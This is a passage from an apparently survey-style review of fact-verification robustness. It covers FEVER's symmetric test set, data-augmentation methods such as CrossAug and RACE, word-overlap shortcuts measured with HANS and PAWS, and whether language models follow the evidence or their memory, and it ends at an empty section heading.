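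The paper describes the gains from merging as modest and attributes this to the 700 symmetric pairs being heavily diluted in FEVER. That description is fair for three of the models, but RoBERTa gained almost 9 points on the symmetric test and lost nothing on FEVER, which is arguably a better result than EWC's. A natural next experiment would be to repeat the symmetric pairs several times in the merged data.

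### ProoFVer and its rivals

Some verifiers forget much less. *ProoFVer* describes one that splits the claim into phrases, matches each with a phrase from the evidence, and labels the relation between the two, for example as equivalent or mutually exclusive. Fixed rules then turn the sequence of relations into a verdict. If the claim has "short story" where the evidence has "novel", the relation is "mutually exclusive" and the verdict is *refutes*.

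The paper compares it with KGAT and CorefBERT, two classifiers that link the evidence sentences in a graph:

| Verifier | FEVER, before → after fine-tuning | FEVER, with L2 | Symmetric, before → after fine-tuning | Symmetric, with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProoFVer | 89.07 → 86.41 | 87.95 | 81.70 → 85.88 | 83.37 |
| KGAT | 86.02 → 76.67 | 79.93 | 65.73 → 84.94 | 73.34 |
| CorefBERT | 88.26 → 78.79 | 84.22 | 68.49 → 85.45 | 77.37 |

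Before fine-tuning on symmetric pairs, ProoFVer scored 81.70% on the symmetric test, 13.21 points more than CorefBERT. Fine-tuning brought all three models to about 85%, but it lowered both classifiers' scores on ordinary FEVER by more than 9 points and ProoFVer's by less than 3. The paper credits ProoFVer's training objective, which is to generate a proof. This is plausible because ProoFVer still learns how phrases relate from the proof for a refuted claim, whereas a classifier learns only that the answer is one of two verdicts.

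ProoFVer's training also used more information. Its training proofs came from dictionaries, a knowledge base and FEVER's records of how annotators had altered each claim. When the researchers skipped the step that uses those records, accuracy on FEVER's development set, with retrieved evidence, fell from about 80% to 58%. A model can also get a high symmetric score without proofs. ALBERT-xlarge scored 87.08%, apparently on the same 712 pairs, after ordinary training on FEVER.

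On 766 adversarial claims from the FEVER 2.0 competition, ProoFVer scored 82.79% and an ALBERT model trained on VitaminC scored 82.51%, a difference of about two claims. ProoFVer had also been trained on 2,100 other claims from that competition. ProoFVer has a clearer advantage in keeping its verdict stable when a search returns more sentences than needed. The extra sentences changed its *supports* or *refutes* verdict for 6.21% of claims, compared with 12.35% for KGAT and 10.27% for CorefBERT.

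### CrossAug: editing the claim, then the evidence

Lee, Won and colleagues (2021), in *CrossAug*, automated the writing of symmetric sets. Their method starts from a supported FEVER claim, such as the claim that *Little Miss Sunshine* was filmed over 30 days. A language model, BART, rewrites it as a false claim, here that filming took less than 10 days. The researchers had trained BART on pairs of true and false claims written by people. The software then compares the two claims, finds the words that changed, looks for the original words in the evidence and replaces them there too. This yields a full set of four:

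| | Original evidence: filming took over 30 days | Edited evidence: filming took less than 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim: over 30 days | supports | refutes |
| New claim: less than 10 days | refutes | supports |

If BART returns the claim unchanged, the software skips it. If BART replaces more than three words, the software keeps the new claim but does not change the evidence, because inserting longer replacements into the evidence often produces nonsense. The method adds 58 new pairs for every 100 in FEVER.

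Lee and colleagues trained BERT five times with each method. Fool Me Twice is a set of claims that people wrote for a game.

| Training | FEVER | Symmetric | Adversarial | Fool Me Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 86.15 | 58.77 | 49.66 | 40.81 |
| Paraphrased claims added | 84.33 | 59.02 | 52.53 | 40.60 |
| Product of experts | 86.50 | 65.30 | 51.07 | 46.69 |
| CrossAug, new claims only | 85.70 | 61.00 | 51.96 | 43.06 |
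| CrossAug, new evidence only | 85.87 | 67.06 | 51.46 | 43.70 |
| CrossAug in full | 85.34 | 68.90 | 51.78 | 44.17 |

Adding paraphrases barely changed the symmetric score, so more data alone isn't enough. Adding new claims raised the score by 2.2 points, and adding new evidence raised it by 8.3. Both additions increase the share of refuted pairs, of which FEVER has few, so a better balance of verdicts can't explain most of the difference between the two gains. Lee and colleagues give a likelier explanation, that a model has to read the evidence when the same claim appears with two versions of it. But the symmetric test also consists largely of altered evidence, so practice on altered evidence may itself help.

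CrossAug was particularly useful when training data were scarce. A model trained with CrossAug on 1% of FEVER's training pairs (2,427) scored higher on the symmetric test than one trained normally on all of FEVER, whereas product of experts helped little or not at all with that amount of data. When data are plentiful, subtracting a claim-only model's output can work better than CrossAug. CLEVER, which does this, beat CrossAug by at least 5.85 points, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues.

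### RACE: editing a chain of evidence

CrossAug's search for matching words works poorly when a verdict depends on several sentences. In *EXPLAIN, EDIT, GENERATE*, Zhu, Si and colleagues (2023) give the example of a claim that the Ford Fusion came out for the 2006 model year and that the Rookie of the Year from the 1997 CART season drives one in a NASCAR series. One evidence sentence gives the model year, another says Patrick Carpentier raced a Ford Fusion in that series, and a third says he was Rookie of the Year. Carpentier's name connects the second and third sentences but doesn't appear in the claim.

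The RACE method first uses a model to mark the decisive words in the evidence. It then replaces a marked date, number or place with another of the same kind, for example 2006 with 2008, or swaps names between sentences. It makes the same change wherever the word occurs, so the chain of evidence stays intact. A classifier checks that the edited evidence now refutes the original claim.

Next, a language model writes ten new claims from the edited evidence. Each must contain at least one of the decisive names or numbers from every sentence. In this case, a new claim might give the model year as 2008, which the original evidence refutes. The classifier discards any claim whose verdict against the original evidence hasn't changed, and the software keeps the remaining claim closest to the original claim. For claims that were already refuted, RACE leaves the evidence unchanged and writes a supported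 claim.

Zhu and colleagues added such claims to HoVer's 18,171 training examples and trained RoBERTa on the result. These are some of their accuracies:

| Added training data | HoVer | FEVEROUS | PolitiHop | FEVER | PubHealth | VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.55 | 69.43 | 48.74 | 76.70 | 53.01 | 67.05 |
| CrossAug | 82.28 | 70.06 | 54.62 | 65.92 | 39.15 | 61.66 |
| ChatGPT | 80.13 | 69.04 | 44.54 | 77.77 | 45.00 | 68.14 |
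| RACE with T5-base | 83.15 | 70.50 | 52.94 | 75.05 | 53.52 | 66.50 |
| RACE with T5-large | 83.18 | 71.55 | 47.06 | 78.11 | 56.59 | 67.71 |

The first three test sets often require several pieces of evidence. RACE's gains on HoVer and FEVEROUS are between 0.6 and 2.1 points. Averaged over the paper's nine test sets, both versions gained less than a point. The changes on PolitiHop look larger, but the scores all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 119, so a single claim changes the score by 0.84 points. RACE's main advantage is that it did little harm, while CrossAug lowered accuracy on PubHealth by almost 14 points.

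The comparison may be unfair to CrossAug. Zhu and colleagues print one example in which CrossAug's "altered" claim is identical to the original. Lee and colleagues skip such claims. If unchanged claims entered the training data labelled *refutes*, those wrong labels could have caused some of the damage.

### Edits that do not change the verdict

Zhu and colleagues evaluated RACE by using a RoBERTa classifier trained on HoVer to measure how often the verdict on a new claim had actually changed. The rate was 95% for RACE, 42% for ChatGPT, 40% for GPT-3 and 31% for CrossAug. The 95% is partly circular because RACE had already used a similar classifier to discard its failures. Before that filtering, its rate was 84%. Three postgraduates who rated 60 examples also preferred RACE. Their ratings are better evidence, though they agreed with each other only moderately.

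Using a classifier as the judge is a problem in itself. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, had language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters alter texts, and asked 90 people to label samples of the results. They compared these labels with the verdicts of 15 judge models:

| Task | Label changed, according to people |
|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 42–73% |
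| News articles, four topics | 62–87% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 100% |

The ranges cover five language models and two ways of prompting them. The judge models often disagreed with people in both directions. They mostly overestimated success on film reviews, and on SNLI they missed 14% to 62% of the changes. Even the best judges were off by 22.78 points on average. Classifiers fine-tuned on the dataset were among the least reliable judges, and RACE relies on such a classifier.

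The perfect score on SNLI is limited evidence because an edit counts as successful if it changes the label at all, even from entailment to neutral. In fact verification, that criterion would accept edits that merely remove the support for a claim, but a symmetric set needs edits that produce the opposite verdict. The human labels are also noisy, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, and each figure comes from only 45 texts.

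A newer system, iFlip, shows what can happen when a classifier's reaction guides the editing. Wang, Wang and Feldhus have a language model alter a text, show the result to a BERT classifier, and send it back with feedback until the classifier predicts the desired label. The table gives the share of SNLI examples for which the prediction changed, first with a single prompt and then with the best kind of feedback:

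| Language model | Premise edited | Hypothesis edited |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 30.5% → 66.0% | 40.4% → 82.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% → 59.6% | 52.4% → 75.4% |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 40.2% → 59.2% | 53.4% → 68.0% |

Feedback helped every model, but the smallest model ended up with the highest rates, which suggests that these rates don't measure the quality of the edits. Some edits may have changed BERT's prediction without changing the correct label. Training on such an edit would teach a verifier the wrong answer.

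The training results fit this explanation. Adding OLMo2-7B's edited premises to SNLI training data lowered accuracy on ordinary test pairs from 40.9% to between 37.4% and 40.4% across the six kinds of feedback tested. Premises edited by people raised it slightly, to 42.3%, and raised accuracy on human-edited test pairs from 33.4% to 50.9%. With edited hypotheses, one kind of feedback raised ordinary accuracy to 44.1%, while human edits raised it to 58.4%. The baseline is close to the 33% expected from guessing, so none of these models had learned the task well. On film reviews, where a few words can settle the answer, machine edits worked about as well as human ones.

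### New cues in the added text

Generated text can contain its own give-away phrases. *IBADR* describes a generator that writes extra training examples with fewer shortcuts, using a weak model to estimate how predictable each example is. The generator soon began to repeat pairs in which one sentence simply negates the other with "not", because the weak model gave such pairs low scores. The researchers countered this by varying the instructions to the generator and regularly updating the weak model. Without these two changes, accuracy on HANS, the test that penalises reliance on word overlap, fell from 71.7% to 67.8%. With them, a BERT verifier scored 70.0% on version 0.1 of the symmetric test and 72.6% on version 0.2, while its accuracy on ordinary FEVER rose from 87.1% to 89.6%.

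RACE can introduce a different cue. In some experiments, Zhu and colleagues also trained on the original claims with the edited evidence. These pairs always have the verdict *refutes*, so a model could learn to predict *refutes* whenever the evidence contains misplaced names, whatever the claim says. The new claims can also be strange. One, based on the film *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, says that Marmalade Atkins directed a 1948 comedy in which Reg Presley played Charlotte Coleman. Marmalade Atkins is a fictional character. The evidence refutes this claim, but a model might reject it without reading any evidence.

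CrossAug balances the verdicts better, because its edited evidence appears once with each verdict. But it copies the changed words from the new claim into the evidence. In the *Little Miss Sunshine* set, a model can get all four verdicts right by checking whether the length of filming in the claim appears word for word in the evidence. Training on many such sets could therefore teach a model to rely on matching words instead of claim wording.

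### When augmentation fails to help

The strongest doubts about this kind of training come from language inference. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) used the sentence pairs that crowd workers had edited for Kaushik and colleagues. They trained RoBERTa on 8,300 original and edited pairs, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, or just the 1,700 originals, and tested each model on MNLI.

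Adding the edited pairs to the 1,700 originals helped, but no more than adding the same number of ordinary pairs. On a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, training with the edits gave worse results than training on the originals alone or with ordinary pairs added. Huang and colleagues suggest that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. They also found that the edited data was less varied, with 42,500 different four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data. If editing a pair takes as long as writing a new one, they see no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data, though they still recommend them for testing.

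The explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) is that a model can learn to rely only on the features that annotators edited. Suppose the premise says that two children are eating pizza, and an annotator changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis to create a contradiction. Every other word now appears with both labels, so a simple model learns to look only at the verb. It then misses the contradiction when the hypothesis says that three children are eating. Ordinary training data might have taught it to check the number too.

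They prove a version of this for a linear model with two groups of useful features, where the edits change only one group. The other group stays the same while the label reverses, so the model treats it as noise, just as it treats the real shortcuts. Under their assumptions, training with the edits gives a larger error than training without them if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the useful signal, measured by the squared length of their average vector.

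Real data show the same pattern. Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time, each set containing either ordinary SNLI pairs or one kind of edit, and tested it on several kinds:

| Training data | Test: word replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: quantity changed | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
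| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on inserted words raised accuracy on that kind of edit by more than 4 points but lowered it by 14 points on changes to negation. Training on replaced phrases, a broader kind of edit, did less harm. The crowd workers' edits also strengthened the dataset's existing links between negation and contradiction, and between word overlap and entailment. The Qwen3-8B model that Aarnes and Setty trained on altered numbers is a recent example of the same problem in fact verification.

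One response to these results is to vary the edits. Joshi and He found that accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more kinds of edit in a training set of fixed size. *SynClaimEval* (2025) reports a similar result for language models that check claims against long documents. Training on machine-written claims with several types of error generally worked better than training only on claims that the document could not verify. The machine-written claims worked best when mixed with ANLI, a set of inference examples that people wrote to fool models.

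Another reply is to change how the pairs are used in training. Ordinary training treats an original and its edited version as unrelated examples. *PairCFR* (2024) trains on them together, with a contrastive objective that compares the model's internal representations of the two. *Mining the Explainability and Generalization* (2024) uses RACE's edits to train a larger language model as a verifier, and also uses the record of which words RACE changed.

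The two lines of research also use different kinds of tests. Huang and colleagues asked whether edited pairs improve accuracy on another ordinary dataset, where the usual cues often still work. The gains from CrossAug and VitaminC were largest on tests where those cues fail. A method can improve accuracy on such tests without improving it on ordinary datasets, and the drop on the negation test shows that even gains on such tests aren't guaranteed.

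### Using the test's own kind of pair for training

An additive model, which scores the claim and the evidence separately and adds the scores, can get at most 75% on complete sets, even after fine-tuning on symmetric pairs. BERT scored 74.8% before fine-tuning, which is within that limit, and 87.1% after, so the fine-tuned model must have combined the claim and the evidence in some way other than adding separate scores.

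Fine-tuning changes how far the result applies beyond the test. Without it, the symmetric score indicates how a FEVER-trained verifier copes with pairs it wasn't prepared for. Afterwards, the score also reflects practice with the way a small group of researchers rewrote Wikipedia sentences. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) discusses the suspicion that models fine-tuned on a challenge set overfit to its quirks. The ProoFVer comparison gives this suspicion some support. After fine-tuning on only 708 pairs, KGAT gained 19 points, and ProoFVer's lead over its nearest rival shrank from 13 points to less than one. So we can learn very little from the fine-tuned scores about which verifier handles unfamiliar evidence best.

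The same trade-off occurs when the evidence is a table. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports that fine-tuning RoBERTa on 100 to 300 altered examples improved its accuracy on similar examples but lowered it on the original test sets.

Test sets built by other researchers are more informative after training on pairs with opposite verdicts. CrossAug gained 10.1 points on the symmetric test, but only 2.1 on the adversarial claims and 3.4 on Fool Me Twice. Smaller gains are expected on the last two sets because they contain other difficulties, but the gap suggests that part of the symmetric gain is specific to that kind of pair. The risk of such narrow gains is greater when software writes both the training and the test pairs. *Causal Walk*, for example, presents a symmetric multi-hop test set made with the help of a language model. A verifier trained on text from a similar model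 might do well on it by recognising familiar kinds of edit. Keeping one kind of edit and one source of edits out of training would show how much of a gain carries over to unfamiliar edits.

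## Whether verifiers rely on word overlap

Training on CrossAug's sets could teach a verifier to match words between claim and evidence. In the general form of this shortcut, the verifier answers *supports* when the two share many words and *refutes* when they share few. Claim-only and evidence-only baselines can't detect this shortcut because it uses both texts.

### Measuring overlap

In natural language inference (NLI), Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, measure overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Word pairs give a stricter measure because they partly capture word order. If *B*(*x*) is the set of neighbouring word pairs in a text *x*, the overlap of claim *c* with evidence *e* is

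overlap(*c*, *e*) = |*B*(*c*) ∩ *B*(*e*)| / |*B*(*c*)|

The claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" has five pairs of adjacent words. Three of them ("is an", "an English" and "English actor") occur in the sentence that describes him as an English actor and director, but only "is an" occurs in the version that describes him as American. The overlap is therefore 3/5 with the supporting sentence and 1/5 with the refuting one. The claim that he is American also has an overlap of 3/5 with its supporting sentence and 1/5 with its refuting one. Choosing *supports* whenever the overlap is above 2/5 therefore gives the right verdict in all four cases.

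*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* includes several example symmetric sets. The table shows the word-pair overlap in four of them, ignoring capitals and punctuation. It also shows the most verdicts an overlap rule can get right in each set, using the best cut-off for that set.

| Set | Overlap, supporting pairs | Overlap, refuting pairs | Best score with word pairs | Best score with single words |
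|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tim Roth | 3/5, 3/5 | 1/5, 1/5 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Magic Johnson | 1/7, 2/5 | 2/7, 2/5 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Aristotle | 1/4, 0 | 1/4, 0 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Stanley Williams | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

In the Magic Johnson set, the claim that he did not play for the Lakers shares more word pairs with the sentence that refutes it than with the one that supports it. In another set, about whether the television network Telemundo broadcasts in English or Spanish, each claim shares the same number of word pairs with both evidence texts. The deciding word has different neighbours in the claim and the evidence, so only the single-word measure reflects the match.

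With one cut-off for all four sets in the table, either measure gets at most 10 of the 16 verdicts right (62.5%). That is close to BERT's 64.4% on the version of the test with complete sets, though four sets picked for a paper are little evidence about the rest of the dataset. A score like BERT's could therefore come from matching words, from claim wording combined with some use of the evidence, or from something else. So a low symmetric score doesn't show that a model relies on overlap, and a high one doesn't rule it out. Utama and colleagues use the symmetric set only to test for cues in the claim, and test for overlap with a separate dataset, PAWS.

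### Overlap in VitaminC and other datasets

*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* plots the word-pair overlap between claims and evidence for each verdict to show how well VitaminC's annotators avoided copying the evidence. In both VitaminC and FEVER, supported claims overlap with their evidence only slightly more than refuted claims do, so the amount of overlap is a weak clue for telling the two verdicts apart.

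"Not enough information" pairs, however, overlap more on average in VitaminC's real edits than in FEVER, as expected, because VitaminC pairs such claims with a sentence about the right subject. For verifiers trained on FEVER claims paired with random sentences, low overlap may have been a better clue to "not enough information" than high overlap was to *supports*. A test with only two verdicts would largely fail to detect that shortcut.

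Near-identical evidence texts weaken the overlap rule. Replacing one word in the evidence changes the number of shared adjacent word pairs by at most two, so for a ten-word claim, which has nine pairs, the overlap changes by at most 2/9. Overlap varies much more than that from claim to claim. A verifier receives one claim and one evidence text at a time, so to use the rule it would need a single cut-off that, for most claims, falls between the overlaps with the two evidence texts.

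But a verifier can still learn a narrower form of the rule, checking whether the changed detail appears in the evidence. If the annotator copies that detail into the claim, the supporting sentence will usually share slightly more words with the claim. Averages can hide this, because the supporting sentence could have the higher overlap in every contrastive pair even though the two distributions look almost the same. The share of pairs in which it does would be a more useful statistic. The claim that more than 90,000 people live in Beaverton avoids the problem, because neither version of the evidence contains that figure.

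Other datasets have larger differences. In *ViFactCheck* (2024), a dataset of claims about Vietnamese news, the average overlap between claim and evidence is 73.9% for *supports*, 66.7% for *refutes* and 64.4% for "not enough information". The gap between *supports* and *refutes* shrinks from 7 points to 2 when the claims are compared with the full article instead.

An overlap-only baseline can show how well such differences predict the label, just as a claim-only model does for wording. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, uses a rule that predicts entailment for the highest overlap, contradiction for the middle range and neutral for the lowest. The rule's weighted F1 was 57.0% on the unfiltered data and 54.1% on the normal version of the final dataset. It was 39.7% on the hard version, so filtering can remove much of the clue. Running the same baseline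 on FEVER and VitaminC would take little compute.

### A test that isolates the shortcut

To isolate the effect of overlap, a test needs supported and refuted claims at both high and low overlap. Suppose the evidence is "At 90 metres, the north tower is taller than the south tower." Four claims could be:

| | Supports | Refutes |
|---|---|---|
| High overlap (8 of 8 word pairs) | The north tower is taller than the south tower. | The south tower is taller than the north tower. |
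| Low overlap (0 of 8 word pairs) | The southern building is the shorter of the two. | The northern building is the shorter of the two. |

A verifier that relies on overlap will wrongly accept the claim at the top right and wrongly reject the one at the bottom left. Swapping "north" and "south" in the evidence gives four more pairs with the same overlap but opposite verdicts. Each claim then appears once with each verdict, so a rule that uses only the claim and the amount of overlap gets exactly four of the eight pairs right.

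To score the test, let *h* be how often the verifier answers *supports* at high overlap, averaged equally over supported and refuted pairs, and let *l* be the same rate at low overlap. The effect of overlap is *h* − *l*. It is 0 for a perfect verifier and 1 for one that uses only overlap. It is also 0 for a verifier that always answers *supports*, and for one that finds paraphrases hard but makes equally many errors in both directions. With two verdicts, *h* follows from the accuracies *A* in the top row:

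*h* = (1 + *A*(high, supports) − *A*(high, refutes)) / 2

The same formula applied to the bottom row gives *l*. The top row alone can be misleading, because a verifier that always answers *supports* makes the same pattern of errors there as one that relies on overlap.

### HANS and PAWS

The two best-known overlap tests cover only the top row. HANS, which McCoy and colleagues built for NLI, contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. In every pair, all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, but only half of the hypotheses are entailed. Its pairs cover overlap in general and two special cases, where the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise or a complete grammatical unit of it.

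BERT's accuracy varied with sentence structure. It got 39% right when the template rearranged people joined by "and" (for example, "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" doesn't entail "The actor saw the doctor"). It got none right when the template swapped subject and object. Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, scoring 76% compared with 97% for linguists, but they did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so overlap doesn't seem to have misled them.

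Adding 30,000 similar examples to the training data fixed most of the errors, but a model that ignores word order still failed where order was essential. BERT sometimes failed on types of example that were withheld from training. After training that included only non-entailed passives, it rejected every entailed passive sentence, so it had apparently replaced one shortcut with another.

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests whether a model can tell if two sentences are paraphrases. The researchers made pairs with almost the same words by swapping words and by translating sentences into German and back. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" are not paraphrases. Five people judged each pair.

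BERT trained on ordinary question pairs from Quora scored 90.5% on other such pairs, but 33.5% on PAWS question pairs. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so BERT did little better than a model that always answers "paraphrase". Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised its PAWS score to 85.0%, with no loss on ordinary questions. The same addition raised the score of a simple model based on word counts only from 29.0% to 30.0%.

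These results are now mainly of historical interest, since stronger models changed the picture within a few years. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, subtract a model's accuracy on high-overlap pairs that break the rule from its accuracy on those that follow it. The table gives median accuracies over six runs on the overlap part of HANS:

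| Model | Passes through the training data | Rule gives the right answer | Rule gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 99.6% | 92.4% |

Longer training cut BERT-base's accuracy gap between the two groups from 93.7 points to 18.5, but its average accuracy over them rose only from about 50% to 53%. It stopped following the overlap rule but didn't learn to judge these sentences, whereas RoBERTa-large did. Ordinary test accuracy barely changed, rising by less than a point for BERT-base. PAWS remained harder, and the best model on it, ELECTRA-large, got 42.0% right where the rule fails.

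Training a small model to discount shortcuts can also help. The method in *UNMASK* (2026) finds shortcuts automatically and discounts them with product of experts. It raised BERT-base's accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS from 9.5% to 54.3%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the 54.3% figure has a standard deviation of 18.9 points over three runs.

### The full range of overlap

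Rajaee and colleagues came closest to the crossed test. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, sorted SNLI's sentence pairs by overlap, and measured accuracy separately for entailed and non-entailed pairs. These are five of their seven overlap ranges:

| Share of hypothesis words in the premise | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
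| All | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 0.8 to under 1 | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 0.4 to under 0.6 | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| Above 0, under 0.2 | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

By the measure above, BERT answered "entailment" 93% of the time at full overlap and 29% of the time in the lowest range above zero, an effect of 64 points. Much of this effect comes from pairs with full overlap. If we compare the 0.8 range with the lowest range instead, the effect is 26 points for BERT and 15 for RoBERTa. So HANS tests an extreme case, and a claim containing one word that the evidence lacks may cause far fewer errors.

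When a hypothesis shared few words with its premise, both models tended to reject it even if it was true. Rajaee and colleagues call this the *reverse bias*. In one of their examples, the premise describes young people playing poker at a table, and the hypothesis describes "youthful human beings" gathered around "a flat surface" to play a card game. Product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs from 29.3% to 62.2%, but neither it nor the other two methods tested reduced the reverse bias much.

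These are ordinary SNLI pairs, not rewordings of the same facts, so they differ in more than overlap. Recognising poker as a card game, for example, takes knowledge as well as the ability to handle new wording. The researchers also acknowledge that SNLI has noisy examples, especially in unusual groups. Non-entailed pairs with full overlap are one such group, so some of the apparent errors there may be due to wrong labels.

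A further experiment suggests that the bias comes from fine-tuning, not pretraining. Without any labelled examples, BERT got 57.5% of entailed HANS pairs and 53.1% of non-entailed ones right. After fine-tuning in the 32-example setting, it got 98.3% and 3.3% right. Balancing the examples by overlap helped somewhat, but the results varied a lot. BERT thus picked up the overlap rule quickly, which fits Bandel and colleagues' finding that models adopt it early and abandon it later.

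### Factual-consistency checks and recent language models

Some factual-consistency checks deliberately use word overlap to measure how well a source supports a statement. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) reports that one such score averaged 0.890 for contradicted claims and 0.780 for supported ones, although a support score should be higher for supported claims. Changing a number or a name leaves most of the shared vocabulary in place, whereas an accurate paraphrase may not.

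The score also had to distinguish claims that the source contradicts from claims that the source doesn't address. Its AUC was 0.008 against a required minimum of 0.65, so it ranked almost all of these pairs in the wrong order. In later versions, the score no longer affects the system's confidence value. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), a paper on checking biomedical claims, likewise keeps overlap only as a secondary measure, useful for spotting empty or copied evidence but not for ranking systems by faithfulness.

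These failures concern scoring formulas and don't show whether overlap affects a language model's judgement. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to do worse on inference pairs with less overlap and longer sentences. That could be the reverse bias, or those pairs could be harder, and overall accuracy can't distinguish between the two explanations. The paper measures overlap by the number of character edits between the two sentences, which also tends to grow with sentence length.

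More direct evidence about what models represent comes from Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They took a sentence *a*, a paraphrase *p*, and a distractor *d* that shares many words with *a* but means something else. At each layer of a model, they turned the three texts into vectors and counted a success if

dist(*a*, *p*) < min(dist(*a*, *d*), dist(*p*, *d*))

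In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the distractor was often too close, even in the later layers. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, helped mainly in those layers. Models trained to compare sentence meanings were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different entity, but struggled when it changed an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

Rizwan and colleagues' finding matters for systems that search for evidence by comparing vectors, since a sentence with the right words and the wrong facts may rank above a paraphrase. It is weaker evidence about verdicts, because they encoded each text separately. A verifier usually processes the claim and evidence together and can compare them word by word, so it may represent two sentences as similar and still correctly classify one as contradicting the other.

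### The evidence for fact verifiers

Researchers sometimes treat three faults as one because each can lead a verifier to ignore what the evidence establishes. Different tests reveal them:

| Fault | What stays fixed | What changes | Result if the fault is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on claim phrases | The claim | The evidence, to a text on another subject | The verdict stays *supports* or *refutes* |
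| Reliance on overlap | The facts | The wording of the claim | The verdict changes |
| Insensitivity to a small decisive edit | Nearly all the wording | One decisive detail in the evidence | The verdict stays the same |

Either of the other two faults can cause the third, but so can memorised knowledge or trouble comparing numbers. The larger FEVER-trained ALBERT model kept its verdict on more than a third of claims when contrasting evidence replaced the original, but that figure alone doesn't identify the cause. In Ismailov and Asanova's programming experiment, 46% of programs still passed the original tests after the researchers swapped a decisive word. This fell to 34% when they also replaced the descriptive function name with a neutral one. Part of the insensitivity therefore came from a familiar name, which is unrelated to overlap between two texts.

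There is good evidence that FEVER-trained verifiers rely on claim phrases and are insensitive to small edits, but the evidence that they rely on word overlap is mostly indirect. The same kinds of model clearly relied on overlap after training on NLI data, and verifiers receive their input in the same format. However, overlap is less useful for predicting the verdict in FEVER, because supporting pairs overlap only slightly more than refuting ones. None of the experiments above tested a fact verifier on pairs in which overlap and the correct verdict varied independently.

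High word overlap may no longer mislead newer models much. After training on VitaminC, Qwen3-8B judged both sentences correctly in 96.6% of numerical contrastive pairs. Overlap alone can't produce that result when both sentences share the same words with the claim. But the test changes the evidence and keeps the claim's wording fixed, so it doesn't show whether the model would reject a true claim that shares few words with the evidence. That error could matter for datasets such as ClimateCheck, where Usmanova and colleagues measured low overlap between social-media claims and the scientific abstracts that serve as evidence. They connect the low overlap with the difficulty of finding the right abstract, but a verifier that treats low overlap as a sign of falsehood could also reject a true claim when given the right abstract.

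## Whether language models follow the evidence or their memory

A language model that has memorised the facts can pass an ordinary verification test without reading the evidence, because correct evidence leads to the same verdict as memory. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, relying on memory without any retrieved documents, averaged 84.0 out of 100 on PR-AUC across nine datasets. PR-AUC measures how well a model's scores separate true claims from false ones. The much smaller Phi-4-mini averaged 76.5 with retrieved documents.

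Comparing models' scores with and without evidence only partly shows whether they follow the evidence or their memory. Bernardelle and colleagues found that correct evidence helped models much less on HoVer than on FEVEROUS. A small gain could mean that the models already remembered the answers, or that they failed to use the evidence. The second explanation seems more likely for HoVer, where the models also did worst from memory.

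Edited evidence shows more clearly than the original whether a model reads the evidence or relies on memory. Suppose a model never reads the evidence, remembers the right verdict for 90% of claims, and guesses between two verdicts for the rest. It scores 95% with the original evidence. If someone then edits the evidence so that every verdict reverses, it scores 5%, while a model that reads the evidence well scores about the same both times.

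Language models usually rely on both the evidence and their memory, and a drop in accuracy can have several causes. *Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3 got 90.0% right on ordinary FEVER data and 76.0% on adversarial data annotated by people. Reliance on memory could explain the difference, but so could the wording of the claims or harder text. The paper's prompting method, which samples several chains of reasoning and takes a weighted vote, raised the scores to 95.4% and 82.3%, narrowing the gap only from 14.0 to 13.1 percentage points.

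### Removing the evidence

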